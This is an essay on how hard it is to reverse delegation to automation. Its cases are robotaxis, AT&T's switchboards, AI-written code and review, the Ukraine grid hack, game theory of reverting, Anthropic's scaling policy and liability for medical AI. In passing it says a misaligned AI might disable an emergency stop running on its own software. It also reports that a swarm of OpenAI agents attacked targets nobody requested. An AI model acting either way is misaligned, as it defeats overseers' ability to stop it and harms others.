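On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle standards, granted Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, an exemption that lets it charge for rides in vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. It was the first exemption of its kind for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July 2028. NHTSA waived rules on manual brakes, mirrors, windscreen wipers and sun visors, among others, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

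NHTSA can withdraw Zoox's exemption fairly easily. It concluded that the vehicles are as safe as ones that meet the waived standards, but Zoox must report crashes and any vehicle that stops where it shouldn't. The agency's head told Reuters that it could "pull the exemption" if major safety problems appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*.

Revoking permission for driverless taxis is easier than converting the vehicles for human drivers. Levin notes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that Waymo uses modified Jaguars and Tesla's robotaxi service relies on its Model Y. If regulators stopped automated driving, those companies could in principle hire drivers. Zoox's vehicles have two benches that face each other and no driver's seat, so no one could drive them. Zoox would have to replace its fleet or stop operating.

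The old standards guaranteed a human fallback, probably unintentionally, because regulators assumed that every car would have a driver. NHTSA is gradually removing that guarantee. In 2022 it stopped requiring manual controls in fully automated vehicles under its crash standards, according to CleanTechnica's *NHTSA* (2022). Other standards still required a brake pedal. NHTSA has proposed, but not finalized, dropping this rule for vehicles that only an automated system will drive, as it announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. The agency also plans to remove the requirements for gear shifters, wipers and defrosters, according to Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026). If all these changes take effect, manufacturers may be able to leave out the controls without an exemption,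 and so without the cap on vehicle numbers that comes with one.

For now, the missing controls matter to almost no one but Zoox. Its exemption covers at most 5,000 vehicles over two years, and the cities where it operates are full of ordinary cars and people who can drive them. Cruise, General Motors' defunct subsidiary, asked for an exemption for its own shuttle but never got one. Tesla has begun producing the Cybercab, which also lacks controls, but has not explained how it will get approval. The cost of rebuilding would become a public problem only if a city came to depend on such fleets and gave up most of its other transport.

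### A company rearranged around its switches

Telephone operators once connected each call by hand at a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches. Operators at one time made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the 20th century. The switches dated from the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt them only in the late 1910s and then took decades to finish. The main obstacle was that nearly every other activity in the business depended on how the operators worked, so AT&T had to change those too. In cities where it installed the switches, it ended up with far fewer operators and more electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors, and the average manager supervised fewer people.

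A company that has made all these changes can't go back just by rehiring operators, because the jobs around them have changed too. The links between switching and those other jobs made it hard to automate, and would presumably have made manual switching hard to restore. This is an inference, since Feigenbaum and Gross studied the move to automation and AT&T never tried the reverse.

The slow pace gave AT&T some protection. According to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the company mechanised over half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. A large part of the network therefore still had operators, supervisors and working switchboards twenty years after the main conversion began. If the new switches had proved seriously faulty, AT&T could have used these manual exchanges to train staff for the converted ones. A firm that converts everything within a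 year has no working manual sites where it can retrain staff.

Electricity companies have also centralised much of the work that staff once did at substations. E&E News, which covers the energy industry, quotes a security specialist who remembered when utilities relied on people like "Fred", who slept at the substation and changed a setting when someone told him to. A substation may still have a manual switch, but the nearest person who knows how to use it may be hours away.

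### Work that outgrows the workforce

In the 1920s AT&T's operators connected more than 60 million calls a day. Each call took some of an operator's time, so twice as many calls needed roughly twice as many operators. Automatic switches let traffic grow without a matching growth in staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exchange with 100 operators installs the switches and its traffic then grows tenfold. Going back to manual connection would take 1,000 operators, and with only the original 100, nine calls in ten would go unconnected.

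As telephone traffic grew, the old workforce became a smaller and smaller part of what going back to human operators would require. Feigenbaum and Gross's research does not establish that traffic eventually exceeded what any human workforce could have handled. Whether it did would depend on how much people were willing to pay for a call.

Software provides a more recent and better measured case. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the code.

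By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each active developer produced 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. Automated review covered 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, while people reviewed 68%, down from 89%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

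These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. In the same amount of time in April 2026, it produced 310, and about 99 had no human review. The number of pull requests without human review therefore rose about ninefold, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before.

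Code quality did not visibly decline. Engineers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. They also consider the company an upper bound, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

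If this company's developers stopped using AI and returned to 21 pull requests a month each, it would need about twice as many developers to keep up its present output. He et al. estimate more cautiously that AI use multiplied each developer's output by 1.46, in which case the company would need about 50% more developers. Either increase would be very expensive, but the work would be well within what a human workforce could handle. The company could also release fewer features, but it would still have to maintain its existing code, which grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026.

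### Can people maintain code that AI wrote?

The evidence on whether AI-generated code is harder to maintain is mixed. Studies cited by He and colleagues found that it brought technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and left developers with a weaker understanding of their own programs. Xu and colleagues found that the extra maintenance fell on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. But when Borg and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that someone else had written with AI, they found no sign that the code was harder to maintain. That result is reassuring about code that a person helped to write, but it is weaker evidence about the growing amount of code that no colleague has read.

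Much also depends on what a company has to give up. The company He and colleagues studied stopped using Cursor, its first AI coding tool, in February 2026, after most of its developers had moved to Claude Code. If one product turns out to be faulty, a company can probably switch to another and use it to explain the existing code. But it would need people who understand the code if the fault affected all the available systems, or if nobody could tell which to trust.

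Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, face the same shortage of reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little stake in a project got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though many of these may have been easy tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

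Organisations have taken opposite positions on human review of code. The software company StrongDM forbids it in the instructions it gives its AI agents, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request. Under this requirement, a project can accept only as much code as its reviewers can handle, so it gives up some of the speed of AI. But the code can't grow much faster than people's knowledge of it, provided that reviewers read what they approve.

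### Restoring Ukraine's grid by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how operators watched the cursors move across their screens while the intruders opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators could not log back in. The attackers also erased software that the companies needed to restart the system remotely.

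The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Crews drove out to them, found the open breakers and closed them by hand. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 15:30, cutting power to 80,000 customers, and had reconnected all of them by 18:56, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. All three companies restored power within three to six hours.

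The automation took much longer to recover. In an alert of 25 February 2016, now on the website of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, government investigators wrote that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations". Sobczak and Behr reported in July that the worst-hit companies had spent months working manually because they could not trust their networks. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the attackers had also damaged some of the substations' communication devices beyond repair. Besides ending the blackout, the old controls therefore let the companies keep supplying electricity while they dealt with the computers.

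This worked partly because the companies had kept the old equipment when they added remote control to it, and still had people who could use it. Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security credited staff who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

The nature of the work also helped, because electricity keeps flowing through a closed breaker without further effort. SANS points out that a local grid goes on supplying power when its control system is down, as long as nothing changes the state of the equipment. The amount of manual work therefore depends on how many breakers crews have to move, and hardly at all on how much electricity people use. In a manual telephone exchange, by contrast, an operator had to connect every call.

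Conditions in Ukraine were also favourable. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's consumers. Sobczak and Behr add that the day was unusually mild and that people in the affected areas were used to power cuts, which suggests the crews had plenty of practice. SANS warned that utilities relying more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way.

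### What a manual control costs

E&E News covered the debate that the attack started among American utilities. Tom Fanning, the head of Southern Company, said the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it." Marty Edwards, who worked on industrial security for the government, thought this would be easier for a utility with its staff in one small region than for one spread across several states. Michael Assante and two other specialists wanted simple backups that no one could reprogram, but only for the most important parts of the grid. Cris Thomas, another security specialist, called manual operation "a step backward" if utilities pursued it instead of better digital defences.

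Whether hand-operated switches are worth keeping depends on their cost, how often they will be needed and how much damage they would prevent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility pays 2 million a year to maintain its switches and keep crews within reach, and expects to need them once in 50 years. It will spend 100 million over that time, so the switches are worth keeping if they would prevent more than that in damage on the one occasion. If accidents with the switches cost another half a million a year, they have to prevent more than 125 million in damage. A utility that can't estimate how often it will need the switches can't do this calculation with any confidence, and before 2015 there was no publicly acknowledged power cut caused by a cyberattack on which to base an estimate.

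A manual control adds the most risk when an unskilled person can reach it while the automation is working well. A passenger who grabs the wheel of a robotaxi could cause a crash that the car would have avoided. Even trained people can make things worse, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did when they took over. Locking the control until a qualified person needs it would reduce this danger, but the control would still make every vehicle more expensive.

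A manual control is also little use if it depends on the system it is supposed to replace. The operators in Ukraine could normally open and close breakers themselves from their screens, but those screens belonged to the network that the attackers had taken over. The switches in the substations worked because nobody could reach them through that network. Like the screens, an emergency stop is vulnerable if it runs on the same software as the AI it is meant to stop, because a misaligned AI might be able to disable it.

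The software company's human reviewers are a weaker kind of manual control. People approved about half of its pull requests without comment, both before and after the rise of AI. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but after AI arrived, the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals and no more reviews with comments than before. A manager who counts every approval as proof that someone understands the code will probably overestimate how many people could work on it without AI.

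## Sunk investment and the penalty for reverting alone

Manual controls and human reviewers cost money every year, while an AI system that an organisation has already paid for may be cheap to keep running. This makes going back expensive even for an organisation without competitors. A firm with competitors may also lose customers to them if it gives up the AI and they don't. These two problems need different remedies, such as a government grant that could pay for new staff and an agreement among rivals that could keep the firm from losing customers.

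### Money already spent

A cost is sunk if nobody can get the money back. A rational decision-maker ignores sunk costs, because they are the same whatever happens next. An office makes a mistake if it keeps a bad AI system only because scrapping it would "waste" the 50 million it paid.

But the office may have a good reason to keep the system even if it ignores the 50 million. It has to compare the cost of running the AI with the cost of rebuilding the human fallback and then running that. Suppose the tax office faces these costs over ten years (invented figures, in millions):

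| | AI system | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Before delegating | 50 to buy + 60 to run = 110 | 120 to run |
| After delegating | 60 to run | 40 to rebuild + 120 to run = 160 |

Before the office delegated, the inspectors cost 10 million more than the AI, so they would have been the better choice if a fault in the AI did more than 1 million of damage a year. After delegation they cost 100 million more, so the fault has to do more than 10 million of damage a year to justify switching back. Of the extra 90 million, 50 million is the AI's purchase price, which no longer counts because it has already been spent, and 40 million is the rebuild cost.

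The reversion test gives the same answer. The inspectors cost 6 million a year more than the AI, so c is 6. With R at 40 and T at 10, (v − 6) × 10 is greater than 40 only if v is above 10.

The AI loses part of this advantage when it wears out or becomes obsolete. If the office has to buy a new system for another 50 million, a fault that does more than 5 million of damage a year is enough to justify going back. The best time to revert may therefore be just before a large renewal, as long as R has not grown too much by then.

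Organisations that rent their AI sink less money in it, because much of the sunk cost is the supplier's. A supplier that has already paid to train a model can still gain by cutting its price almost to the cost of running it, if that keeps a customer from leaving. Running AI is not always cheap, however. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that operating costs had constrained AI use for about 20% of respondents.

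### A game between two firms

Now suppose two competing firms both use an AI that they would be better off without. Each earns 2 million a year while both use it and would earn 3 million if both reverted. A firm that reverts alone earns nothing. What the other firm earns in that case decides what kind of problem they have. The table gives one firm's earnings:

| | Rival keeps the AI | Rival reverts |
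|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the AI | 2 | 4 or 2.5 |
| Firm reverts | 0 | 3 |

If the figure is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The firm does better by keeping the AI whatever its rival does. It earns 2 rather than 0 if the rival keeps its AI, and 4 rather than 3 if the rival reverts. The same is true of the rival, so both keep the AI and earn 2. Promising each other to revert doesn't help unless someone penalizes breaking the promise, because each firm would gain 1 by breaking it while the other reverts.

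If the figure is 2.5, each firm prefers to revert as long as the other does, and keeps the AI only for fear of reverting alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A firm will revert if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it thinks its rival will revert with probability p, it can expect 3p from reverting and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from keeping the AI, so reverting is better only if p is above 0.8.

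A moderate penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A fine of 1.5 for using the AI would reduce the payoff of 4 to 2.5 and the payoff of 2 to 0.5. A firm would then revert if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do so. With a fine above 2, reverting would be the better choice whatever its rival did.

Firms that compete for many years can do some of the enforcement themselves. If one cheats, the other can bring back its AI, so the cheater gains 1 for a while but then earns 2 instead of 3 every year after that. This threat works only if the honest firm notices quickly and can survive until its AI is running again.

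These figures exclude the rebuild cost. If each firm had to pay 4 million to restore its human fallback, it would need four years to recover that money even under a perfectly enforced agreement, because it gains only 1 million a year from the agreement.

### Markets, armies and AI laboratories

Markets in which firms compete on price tend towards the prisoner's dilemma. If AI lowers costs, a firm that keeps it after its rivals have reverted can undercut them and take their customers. But governments can fine firms, so enforcement is at least possible. The assurance game fits better where firms mainly need to work together. For example, a railway gains nothing from keeping an old gauge once its neighbours have converted. A firm might profit from reverting alone where customers pay extra to deal with a person.

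Military rivalry is probably the hardest case. An army that kept its automated weapons after its enemy gave them up might win a war because of them. Software is easier to hide than missiles, and no court can reliably punish a powerful state for keeping it. But if both sides came to believe that the weapons might start a war by accident, each might prefer to get rid of them, and inspections could assure each side that the other had done so.

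If a few months' lead brings in most of the customers or helps a company build still better AI, a laboratory gains a great deal by carrying on while others wait, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But if its managers believe that racing could end in a disaster that would also hurt them, they may prefer to slow down if the others do too.

### How large the penalty is in 2026

The assumption that a firm reverting alone gets zero is extreme. If AI adds little to what a firm can sell, the firm loses little by giving it up. Software is a good place to check how much AI adds, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

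In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions users can install.

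By these estimates, a developer who gave up AI would make 64% fewer commits but publish only 23% fewer releases. A competitor who cares about finished software would therefore gain much less from this than the drop in commits suggests.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. A simplified version of one stage of their model, with equal weights for the two inputs, is

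Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the code coming in, H is the human effort and Y is what comes out. If X and H both start at 1, raising X to 2.8 raises Y by 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The number of new apps also rose in the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not. The researchers cannot tell whether many of these apps are poor or users need time to find them. They also have little information on software quality or on programs that companies write for internal use.

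In the McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, while the share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant, although 80% said it made them personally more productive.

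These figures suggest that most firms could give up AI today without great losses, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a firm that gains nothing from AI may still lose by giving it up alone. In the two-firm game, both firms earn less with AI than without it, yet reverting alone would still ruin either one. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, adopting AI may leave profits flat while a firm without it can no longer match the lower prices. If apps compete for a fixed amount of people's time, a developer who releases fewer apps may lose users to rivals even though AI has not increased total app use.

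A better test would compare similar firms that do and don't use AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for individual developers, and finds that the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month for AI users and 75 for non-users. But characters typed are an even less direct measure of finished work than commits, and more active developers may be more likely to adopt AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions (small units of code) produced in the United States, yet raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

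Experiments on how AI affects developers' speed have become harder to run because many developers refuse to work without it. In early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. When it began a new experiment that August, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks these refusals probably make the measured speed-up too low. This reluctance could be part of the penalty for reverting alone, since a company that banned AI might lose some of its staff.

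The penalty is therefore probably modest for most firms now, though it seems to be growing. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, so giving it up would have reduced a developer's releases by about 9%, while giving up the full set of tools would have reduced them by 23%. Human review helps keep the penalty this low. As other companies follow the one that He and colleagues studied and hand review to AI too, a developer who works without AI could fall much further behind.

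### Restraint by AI developers

A laboratory that slows down alone faces much the same penalty as a firm that reverts alone. Anthropic originally promised to accept that penalty in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

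Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused developer could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

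Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

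Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. It will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety measures, provided it has strong evidence that all those with such models can make a similar case. Anthropic would lose little by waiting alone when it has a large lead, and when its competitors are careful, it is promising to cooperate in an assurance game. It doesn't promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by delaying alone.

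Anthropic's chief executive returned to the problem in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, he argued, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
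2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the evaluators. The evaluators fit the assurance game well, because each company needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

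Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the evaluator commitment. Elon Musk also backed Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race rewards the wrong behaviour but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Amodei's company was winning, and a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most.

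Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. On 30 November the company went further and postponed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks, to January, and that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. This wait is a brief but literal reversion, because for two weeks the company does without its newest AI for work it would otherwise delegate to it.

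Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do much damage. But one day's price is poor evidence, especially for a company that had only just gone public. Six weeks is also short, but Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

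Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. He may have other reasons for the difference, but it is what one would expect if a company can wait longer when its competitors have to wait too. He still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that some safety experts think his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

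According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic and OpenAI took steps to slow development but kept releasing frontier models, including two from Anthropic in November. Laboratories seem willing to match each other on easy measures, such as admitting evaluators. A slowdown long enough for a laboratory to lose its lead looks more like a prisoner's dilemma and would probably require a law.

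An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The two countries have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may help each country learn about the other's incidents, but it can't confirm that either has slowed down.

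## When law makes the use of AI obligatory

A firm that gives up AI can lose customers to competitors, and courts can also make it pay damages. If a hospital stops using a diagnostic AI and one of its doctors then misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will ask why nobody ran the scan through software that would probably have caught it.

A patient's lawyer could argue that a hospital was negligent for not using an AI tool, because it fell below the standard of care expected of a reasonable professional. A tool that is affordable and better than the old method can become part of that standard without a legislature voting on it. Insurers and hospitals then have a reason to insist on the tool, and people get less practice at working without it.

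### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but the two tugs missed it because their masters' personal radios were not working.

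In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held that following industry practice did not excuse a tug owner for failing to supply radios, though only one coastal line supplied them to its tugs. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable, and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The court found the tugs unseaworthy and held them liable for part of the loss.

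Hand wrote that courts could demand a precaution that nobody in an industry took, but he did not have to rely on that principle, because some tugs carried working radios. He also had evidence that a radio could have prevented the loss, since the master of the Montrose testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a forecast. A patient who sues over a failure to use AI would likewise need to show that the AI would probably have prevented the harm.

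*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) traces the modern American test for negligence to a later opinion of Hand's. The test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. In a made-up example, an AI check costs $20 a scan and lowers the chance of missing a brain bleed by 1 in 10,000, and a missed bleed does $1 million of harm. The check prevents $100 of expected harm per scan, so under the test, leaving it out is negligent at $20 but would not be at $150.

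Under this test, deskilling can strengthen the duty to use AI. If radiologists lose practice and would miss two more bleeds in every 10,000 scans without the AI, the check prevents $300 of expected harm. The check is then obligatory even if it costs $150, although the AI has not improved.

### How quickly medicine changes its standard

American courts used to be more lenient with doctors than with tug owners. A doctor who followed the customs of the profession, or even of the local area, was usually not held liable. That protection has weakened. Froomkin and colleagues cite a finding that by 2009 almost half the states judged doctors by what was reasonable, regardless of what most doctors did.

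X-rays show how the standard of care can change. In 1910 a Washington State court heard that doctors used them only "as a matter of extreme care" and refused to treat failure to use them as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a malpractice claim. Automated defibrillators became the standard for first responders in 1988, about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use.

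However, courts seldom demand much more than a profession's usual practice. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that an eye doctor should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although ophthalmologists did not routinely test people that young. No other court followed the decision directly.

Electronic monitoring of a baby's heart during labour suggests that a legal standard can also outlast the evidence for it. Early studies indicated that monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but according to Froomkin and colleagues, malpractice verdicts continued and doctors use the monitors in about 85% of American births. Some of the sources they cite harshly criticise trial lawyers, and hospitals may have other reasons to keep the monitors. Still, a doctor who doubts a diagnostic AI could face the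 same difficulty, because lawsuits may continue for years after the research has changed.

### From legal duty to lost expertise

Froomkin and colleagues apply this history to a future in which AI is demonstrably better than doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. A hospital that relied on human diagnosis would then run a legal risk, which it could reduce by using the AI. The change could come faster than with earlier medical technology because a hospital can send its scans to a remote system instead of installing an expensive machine.

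Doctors who use the AI would also find it risky to disagree with it. If a doctor overrules a system with a better record and turns out to be wrong, the patient has a strong legal case, so insurers would be reluctant to let doctors overrule it. The hospital is then paying for both the AI and a specialist who rarely dares to contradict it. The hospital can save money by employing fewer specialists, which leaves fewer places to train new ones. In the reversion test, the lawsuits raise c and the loss of specialists raises R.

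The loss of specialists could also make faults harder to find. Developers mostly train diagnostic AI on the judgements of practising doctors. If nearly all new records came from AI diagnoses instead, and the AI consistently mistook one disease for another, doctors would treat patients accordingly and the records would include few patients who did better after a different diagnosis. An auditor would then have little evidence of the error. Missed tumours are especially easy to overlook because they can take years to show, whereas a surgeon who operates and finds no tumour knows at once that the diagnosis was wrong.

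Froomkin and colleagues consider several remedies. Exempting doctors from any duty to use AI would deprive patients of better diagnoses, and hospitals would still want to save money on specialists. A tax on medical AI could pay for a small corps of expert radiologists to check the systems and produce new training data, but nobody knows how large the corps should be. They prefer to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. They admit that this would be expensive, that some patients might not be able to afford it, and that courts would have to work out what "meaningful" requires.

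They also doubt that the reviews would produce enough data. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of 100,000 scans and reviewers correctly overrule it in a fifth of those cases. That gives developers 1,000 corrections to learn from. If the AI's error rate falls to 1% and reviewers still catch a fifth of the errors, developers get only 200. The reviewers also get fewer chances to learn when they are right to disagree with the AI.

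### Why liability can discourage AI

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, saw nearly the opposite incentive in existing law. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they worked through eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and the patient was harmed. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of an unusual dose takes a legal risk. The safest course is to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which gives up much of its value.

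HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues as predicting that following AI would work as a legal defence "well before" doctors became liable for rejecting it. That would leave a period in which doctors could safely follow AI or reject it.

The two accounts are compatible because they describe different stages. Froomkin and colleagues start from an AI that everyone knows to be better, while Price and colleagues start from one that is not yet part of normal care. Neither group says how long the period between these stages will last. American law could prolong that period because it protects doctors who follow an approach supported by a minority of their profession. But Froomkin and colleagues think this defence would generally fail if the minority were simply refusing to adopt a demonstrably better technique.

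English law may be slower to impose a duty to use AI. A doctor there is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice and that opinion has a logical basis. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better average accuracy cannot by itself oblige a doctor to use AI. For a duty to arise, she argues, medical institutions must also have endorsed the system, and the doctor must have enough information to judge when to rely on it. One of her reasons is that a system can be better on average and still systematically harm a minority of patients.

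On her account, an official guideline may be the decisive step. English courts treat the guidelines of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) as strong evidence of reasonable practice, and they expect doctors who depart from them to explain why. If NICE endorsed a diagnostic AI, working without it would become much riskier legally. But NICE could withdraw its endorsement if the AI proved faulty, which would protect every doctor who stopped using it.

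No known court decision, professional guideline or payer rule from 2025 or 2026 treats a doctor's failure to use AI as a fault. Real negligence cases about medical AI are still too rare to study, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). In focus groups on liability reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 American and European surgeons did not regard AI as part of today's standard of care, but many expected it to become so.

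### How mock jurors judge doctors

Without real cases to study, researchers have asked people to judge invented ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor who consulted an AI on the dose of a cancer drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

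| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Non-standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's agreement with the doctor raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. These mock jurors therefore gave more weight to the AI's advice than to normal medical practice.

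The effect was smaller when Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. The AI's agreement added 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. The two studies recruited people through different companies and worded the question slightly differently, so the smaller effect need not mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI. Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The doctors, too, considered it less reasonable to reject an AI's advice to give standard care than to accept it (5.31 against 6.03).

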